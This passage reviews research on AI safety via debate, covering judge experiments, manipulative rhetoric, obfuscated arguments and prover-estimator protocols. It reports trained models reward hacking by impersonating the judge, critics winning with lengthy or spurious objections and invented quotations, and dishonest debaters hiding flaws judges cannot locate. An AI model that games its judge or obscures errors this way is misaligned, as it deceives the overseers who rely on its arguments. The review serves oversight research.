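Consultancy, in which people hear from an adviser with no opponent, also changed many people's minds, but about as often toward the wrong answer as toward the right one, so it didn't make them more accurate. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the main debate experiment.

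Most of these debates were about facts. One was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and a debater arguing for the true statement could win by mentioning Concorde. No text was hidden from the judges, but they were told not to look anything up, and many probably lacked the relevant knowledge. The debates may again have helped mainly by giving the judges information.

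Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and combining their existing answers. The majority was right 43% of the time before reading the debate and 63% after. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 46% and 65%.

Most of this gain came from the debate rather than the voting. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of them will be right about 63% of the time, so voting adds only about four points. Voting also makes a group less accurate when its members are usually wrong, which lowers the starting figure and makes the rise look larger. Discussion had no measurable benefit in small groups that talked for three to ten minutes, where accuracy was 63% before and 62% after.

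*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win over human judges with manipulative rhetoric. Each of 369 people judged one AI-written debate about one of four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches by adding logical fallacies, using unnecessary jargon, making the speeches longer, or returning repeatedly to information that had appeared early on. They did this to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to its opponent in others.

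The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side compared with an ordinary debate (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). A side was therefore about 17 points more likely to win when it used the rhetoric than when its opponent did. The researchers had kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and of none in the other. Unscreened rhetoric might have had less effect.

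For fallacies alone, the estimated shift was 7.1 points, with a confidence interval from −3.9 to 18.0, which is compatible with no effect or a large one. None of the four methods had a statistically significant effect by itself, and their estimates were similar. The study is good evidence that manipulation can work in a debate, but it does not show that fallacies in particular fool judges.

After giving their verdicts, people who had seen a manipulated debate answered questions about bias. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation. Those who identified the side were less likely to have voted for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

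When the side accusing the culprit spoke first, 63% of judges were right, compared with 41% when it spoke second. This was the biggest difference, and the researchers interpret it as an effect of speaking order. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. In an earlier experiment, an AI judge instead favoured the second speaker (Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*).

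The two figures average to an overall accuracy of about 52%, close to chance. The study had no group that judged the cases without a debate, so it can't show whether the debates helped.

### Choosing a side or finding the error

Nearly all debate studies score a judge's choice between two answers, whereas experiments on proofs and reasoning traces often test whether a reader can find a planted error. A judge can succeed at one task and fail at the other. Suppose two debaters argue about whether n³ − n is always a multiple of 24 when n is odd, and the one who correctly says "yes" uses the argument with the false step 5. A judge who spots the false step and votes against that debater has found the error but chosen the wrong answer, while a judge who misses it and votes "yes" is scored as correct.

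Judges can also choose the right side because the other side seemed evasive, just as mock juries sometimes reached the right verdict after discussing the experts' fees. The rise from 48% to 59% therefore can't be compared with the share of readers who located an error in a reasoning trace.

Scoring only the answer can also make the judge's task harder. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge had to decide whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct, whatever the quality of the working. If a critic exposed a bad step, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was right, whereas a judge who only had to assess the disputed step could have stopped there.

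An experiment on planted errors would give people long arguments, some of them sound, and ask them to name the bad step or say that there was none. People would see a valid critique that identified the real error, a false one that blamed a sound step, or no critique. This would show how often valid critiques lead people to the error and how often false ones lead them away from it. Labelling errors in long arguments takes expensive expert time, as *FindTheFlaws* points out, which may be why such experiments are rare.

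### Training with debate

A judge who performs well with untrained debaters may do worse once the debaters have learned what wins. In an encouraging early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a model by having it debate itself about texts the judge could not see. An AI judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but not significantly more accurate as consultants, which argue without an opponent, improved.

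Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems with a weaker AI judge's verdicts as its only reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that won whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones then stayed roughly steady for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it was rewarded using the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

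This worked only because the researchers restricted the critic. In early trials with no word limit, the critic learned to write long objections and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but a subtle error may take more words to explain. Even when told to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to object to them because it got no reward for agreeing. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

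Another 2026 experiment, by Wells and others, had a similar design. Kenton and colleagues report that its solver became more accurate, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They note that Wells's model worked on easier problems and could already solve most of them before training, which they think is why Wells's team weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. It isn't clear whether either difference explains the contrasting results. In principle, though, debate training could go wrong when errors are rare. If almost every solution is right, a critic that gets no reward for agreeing can do better mainly by making false objections more convincing.

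Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic mistakes by judges could let dishonest debaters win. If a judge reliably trusts long or confident objections, debaters can win by making them, and will tend to learn to do so in training. They can't learn to exploit occasional random mistakes, because no strategy makes those more likely. Jiang, Chen and colleagues raise a related concern in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), that debate rewards persuasiveness. They propose that the AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement.

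Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries with different kinds of judges could reduce the problem, since an argument that exploits one judge's weakness might not work on the others. Carro and colleagues' tests of AI panels offer some support. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 51% before the judges discussed the debate to 48% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. In panels of seven drawn from several models, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personal backgrounds to imitate, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Also, no one had trained the debaters to beat these panels.

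## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A debater can know that an opponent's conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step of the argument is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often create this situation in tests that used people as both debaters and judges. They call an argument obfuscated when it contains an error that neither side can locate.

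### How a false answer came to rest on plausible steps

The debates were about physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The judges were online workers. The early ones were often careless, so the researchers began accepting only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but probably could not solve the problem themselves.

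In early debates, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers or later changed what they had meant by a word. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano required each debater to state separate claims. The other debater could object to them, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. The judge only had to settle the small claim at the end. Under these rules, an honest debater who knows which claim is false can steer the debate towards it.

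The rules don't help if the honest debater doesn't know. Suppose F is a false conclusion, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, step 1 is wrong. If A is true, step 2 is wrong, because it leads from a true statement to a false one. Either way, exactly one step is wrong, and the honest debater can't tell which. The dishonest debater can then defend each step with two smaller ones, using another uncertain statement, and exactly one of the four will be wrong. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 steps, and one of them is wrong. In the physics debates, the uncertain statements were claims about the problem that an honest debater might also have made.

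Someone can be sure an argument is wrong without finding the mistake, and this is common in number theory. If 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave remainder 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so we know 91 is not prime without having found a factor. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which is about 9.5 for 91. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that 91 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. The remainder shows that one of these two claims is false, but not which one.

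Anyone can factor 91 by trying 7. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A test like the one above is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. The honest debater can say only that one of the two ranges must contain a factor. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the ranges, nearly every range a judge could examine really has no factor in it.

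The dishonest debater can also use this reply, by saying that some step is wrong in the honest debater's proof that the test works, without knowing which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this would fool a judge in the RSA case, because experts would probably find a mistake in the proof if there was one, but nobody expects them to find a factor. They saw no such difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long. One had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

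This is evidence that the problem arises in practice, but it doesn't show how often. The report gives no error rates for judges, and the researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes wrote that her recipe might not work for every false claim. She also thought the honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

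### One flaw among many steps

If exactly one of n steps is wrong and a judge checks k of them at random, the chance that the judge checks the flawed step is k/n. With 1,000 steps, checking 50 gives a 5% chance, and a 95% chance requires checking 950. If the judge recognises the flaw only 60% of the time when checking that step, the chance of finding it with 50 checks is 3%.

Random checks work much better when an argument can survive a few mistakes. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 50 randomly chosen steps from a failed argument will include a wrong one more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters can't find flaws, we can trust only arguments that are small enough or robust enough for random checking.

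Asking how likely each step is to be right doesn't solve the problem either. A judge who gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being right should give the whole argument only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge must be about 99.9% sure of each step.

The steps of an obfuscated argument are not independent, however. Someone who knows that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, but not which one, should give each step a 99% chance of being correct and the whole argument 0%. A cautious judge might also give 99% to each step of a sound argument. Estimates of 99% for every step are therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 99% for the whole argument.

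Finding no mistake is only weak evidence that an argument is sound until the judge has checked most of it. Suppose a judge thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flawed step. If the judge checks ten steps and finds no mistake, they should be 53% sure that the argument is sound. After 90 steps, they should be 91% sure.

If a debater can find the flaw, the judge can skip nearly all of this work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge must still read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. The paper's figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input is close to the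 minimum. Longer computations require more, and the paper's formula gives 43 bits for a trillion steps.

These numbers are counts of binary digits, and a person may take much longer to judge a disputed claim than to read one digit. More importantly, the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the wrong step. It therefore doesn't cover obfuscated arguments, and the paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

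### Judging one step without seeing the rest

If an argument is too long for one person to check, many people could each take a small part. The research organisation Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

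The participants had not read the review. Each judgement concerned one step, for instance how likely a subclaim was to be true given its quotations, or how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. The researchers accepted an argument only if every step passed.

The study compared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, people saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, they also saw subclaims linking the quotations to the main claim, and the arguments averaged about four steps.

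| Version | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 26 of 26 | 23 of 25 |
| Depth 1 | 24 of 26 | 16 of 25 |
| Depth 2 | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 |

People who saw only the claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. The arguments helped, but even at depth 2 the procedure rejected 58% of the true claims. Such rejections are likely when every step must pass. If people had an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, they would reject about 59% of sound four-step arguments.

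The gain is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for each depth after seeing the data. The depth-2 figures give a d′ of about 1.5, but with another cut-off that the researchers used to study mistakes, people rejected 16 of the 25 false claims and 12 of the 24 true ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. The results do not show a reliable difference between depths 1 and 2.

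Some people who rejected true claims may have been right that the argument was bad. With the second cut-off, mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections. The experiment still counted these rejections as errors because it scored people only on whether they judged the main claim correctly.

Readers made other mistakes because they had not seen the whole text. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and it was supported with quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that one character was a college graduate and that the reviewer was calling adults immature. This information was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression.

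Missing evidence caused even more trouble. Another argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. The reviewer actually valued the film's artistic treatment of history. The other expert could not explain the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations. People overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted with the second cut-off.

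Some of these problems can be fixed. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in the critic's own words, and Barnes and Christiano let debaters dispute whether a set of true claims supports the answer. They also proposed guarding against words that change meaning between steps by questioning a saved copy of the AI debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is under discussion. An impression that builds up over several paragraphs is harder to preserve. For example, one review never said that the film was good but made this clear through its description of the scenes.

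### Stating doubts instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest critic doesn't have to find the wrong step. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, assigns a probability that each part of the argument is true.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
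2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the main claim was too high or too low. It gains if the new probabilities differ from the old one in that direction, and loses if they differ in the other.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the process repeats with that subclaim.
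5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining small claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator was off and in which direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the prover's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither system can identify which. The estimator can consistently give each subclaim 90% and the whole argument 0%, because one subclaim must be false. If the prover picks a subclaim and challenges the 90% as too low, it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time. The tenth time, it will lose 0.9. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument.

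An honest prover needs a way to win against an estimator that is too doubtful. If the estimator gives a true claim a probability of only 10%, the prover can support the claim with true subclaims. The estimator must then either give all the subclaims high probabilities, which contradicts the 10%, or give some of them low probabilities. If it gives a subclaim a low probability, the prover can pursue that subclaim until a person confirms it. The possible rewards grow each round so that catching the estimator late makes up for earlier losses.

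This fails if the conclusion depends on all 100 steps. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being correct and the whole argument a 0% chance, just as it would if one step were wrong. An honest prover could gain very little, because each step's estimate is only one percentage point too low.

The protocol therefore requires stability, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most do. Changing that conclusion would require overturning 17 of the 66, or about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the studies favoured the drug, overturning one would be enough, and ρ would be 50.

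Under the guarantee, an honest prover who has a stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim can earn a positive average reward whatever the estimator does. It also ensures that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average gains small using computing power comparable to the prover's. The computing power is comparable only if the prover splits each claim into a few parts, because the bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim. The 2025 version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

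### How much the stability condition rules out

Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In her comments on the 2025 version, she objected that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step, and that the protocol did not solve her original examples. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, but ρ is n for an argument that needs all n steps, so her objection largely stands.

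Brown-Cohen and Irving reply that the condition affects only the protocol's usefulness, because a dishonest prover still can't gain from an unstable argument. That is better than accepting false answers, but a judge can already be safe by refusing to trust any long argument, as Barnes pointed out. She and Christiano had asked how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both when they are unstable.

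Later work suggests this is hard to avoid. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler protocol. The critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter most. In the first case, the prover loses. In the second, if the argument is wrong, each pick leads to a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. In the drug example, a random choice among the favourable studies finds a bad one about a quarter of the time.

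In a debate with three rounds, 99 subclaims in each and a ρ of 4, a full check would involve 99³, or about 970,000, small claims. One random debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/64, so about 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, give a 95% chance of exposing it. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each question, not just on average. But Li and colleagues also prove that the number of judgements must grow in this way under any protocol that can learn what people would say only by asking them. Any such protocol needs a nearly complete check when a conclusion depends on every step.

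For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof assistant such as Lean check the steps and reserving debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Such claims can have stable arguments if there is enough independent evidence, but a judge may find it hard to tell whether the evidence is independent. If most of the 66 favourable drug studies used the same faulty test, discovering the fault could overturn all the studies that relied on it.

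The guarantees also depend on the person who judges the last small claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If people reliably misjudge a claim, the protocol will reward the misjudgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some parts of a hard research question will remain difficult even after the question is divided, and that experts will disagree about them. Ought's participants disagreed widely about single steps consisting of a claim and a few quotations.

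### Tests of the protocol

No published study seems to have tested prover-estimator debate with people. Irving has said he hopes for more debate experiments with human participants and for datasets that probe obfuscated arguments. Barnes favours well-trained judges who engage deeply, and would ask whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts, with larger models in place of the human judge. The training did not work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

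Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's rewards do not reliably produce the intended behaviour in training. This held in their set-up, but the models were weak, the larger models' verdicts were noisy and the debates were short. They also did not measure obfuscation or give the estimator any arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw, so their experiment can't show whether the protocol would handle such arguments.
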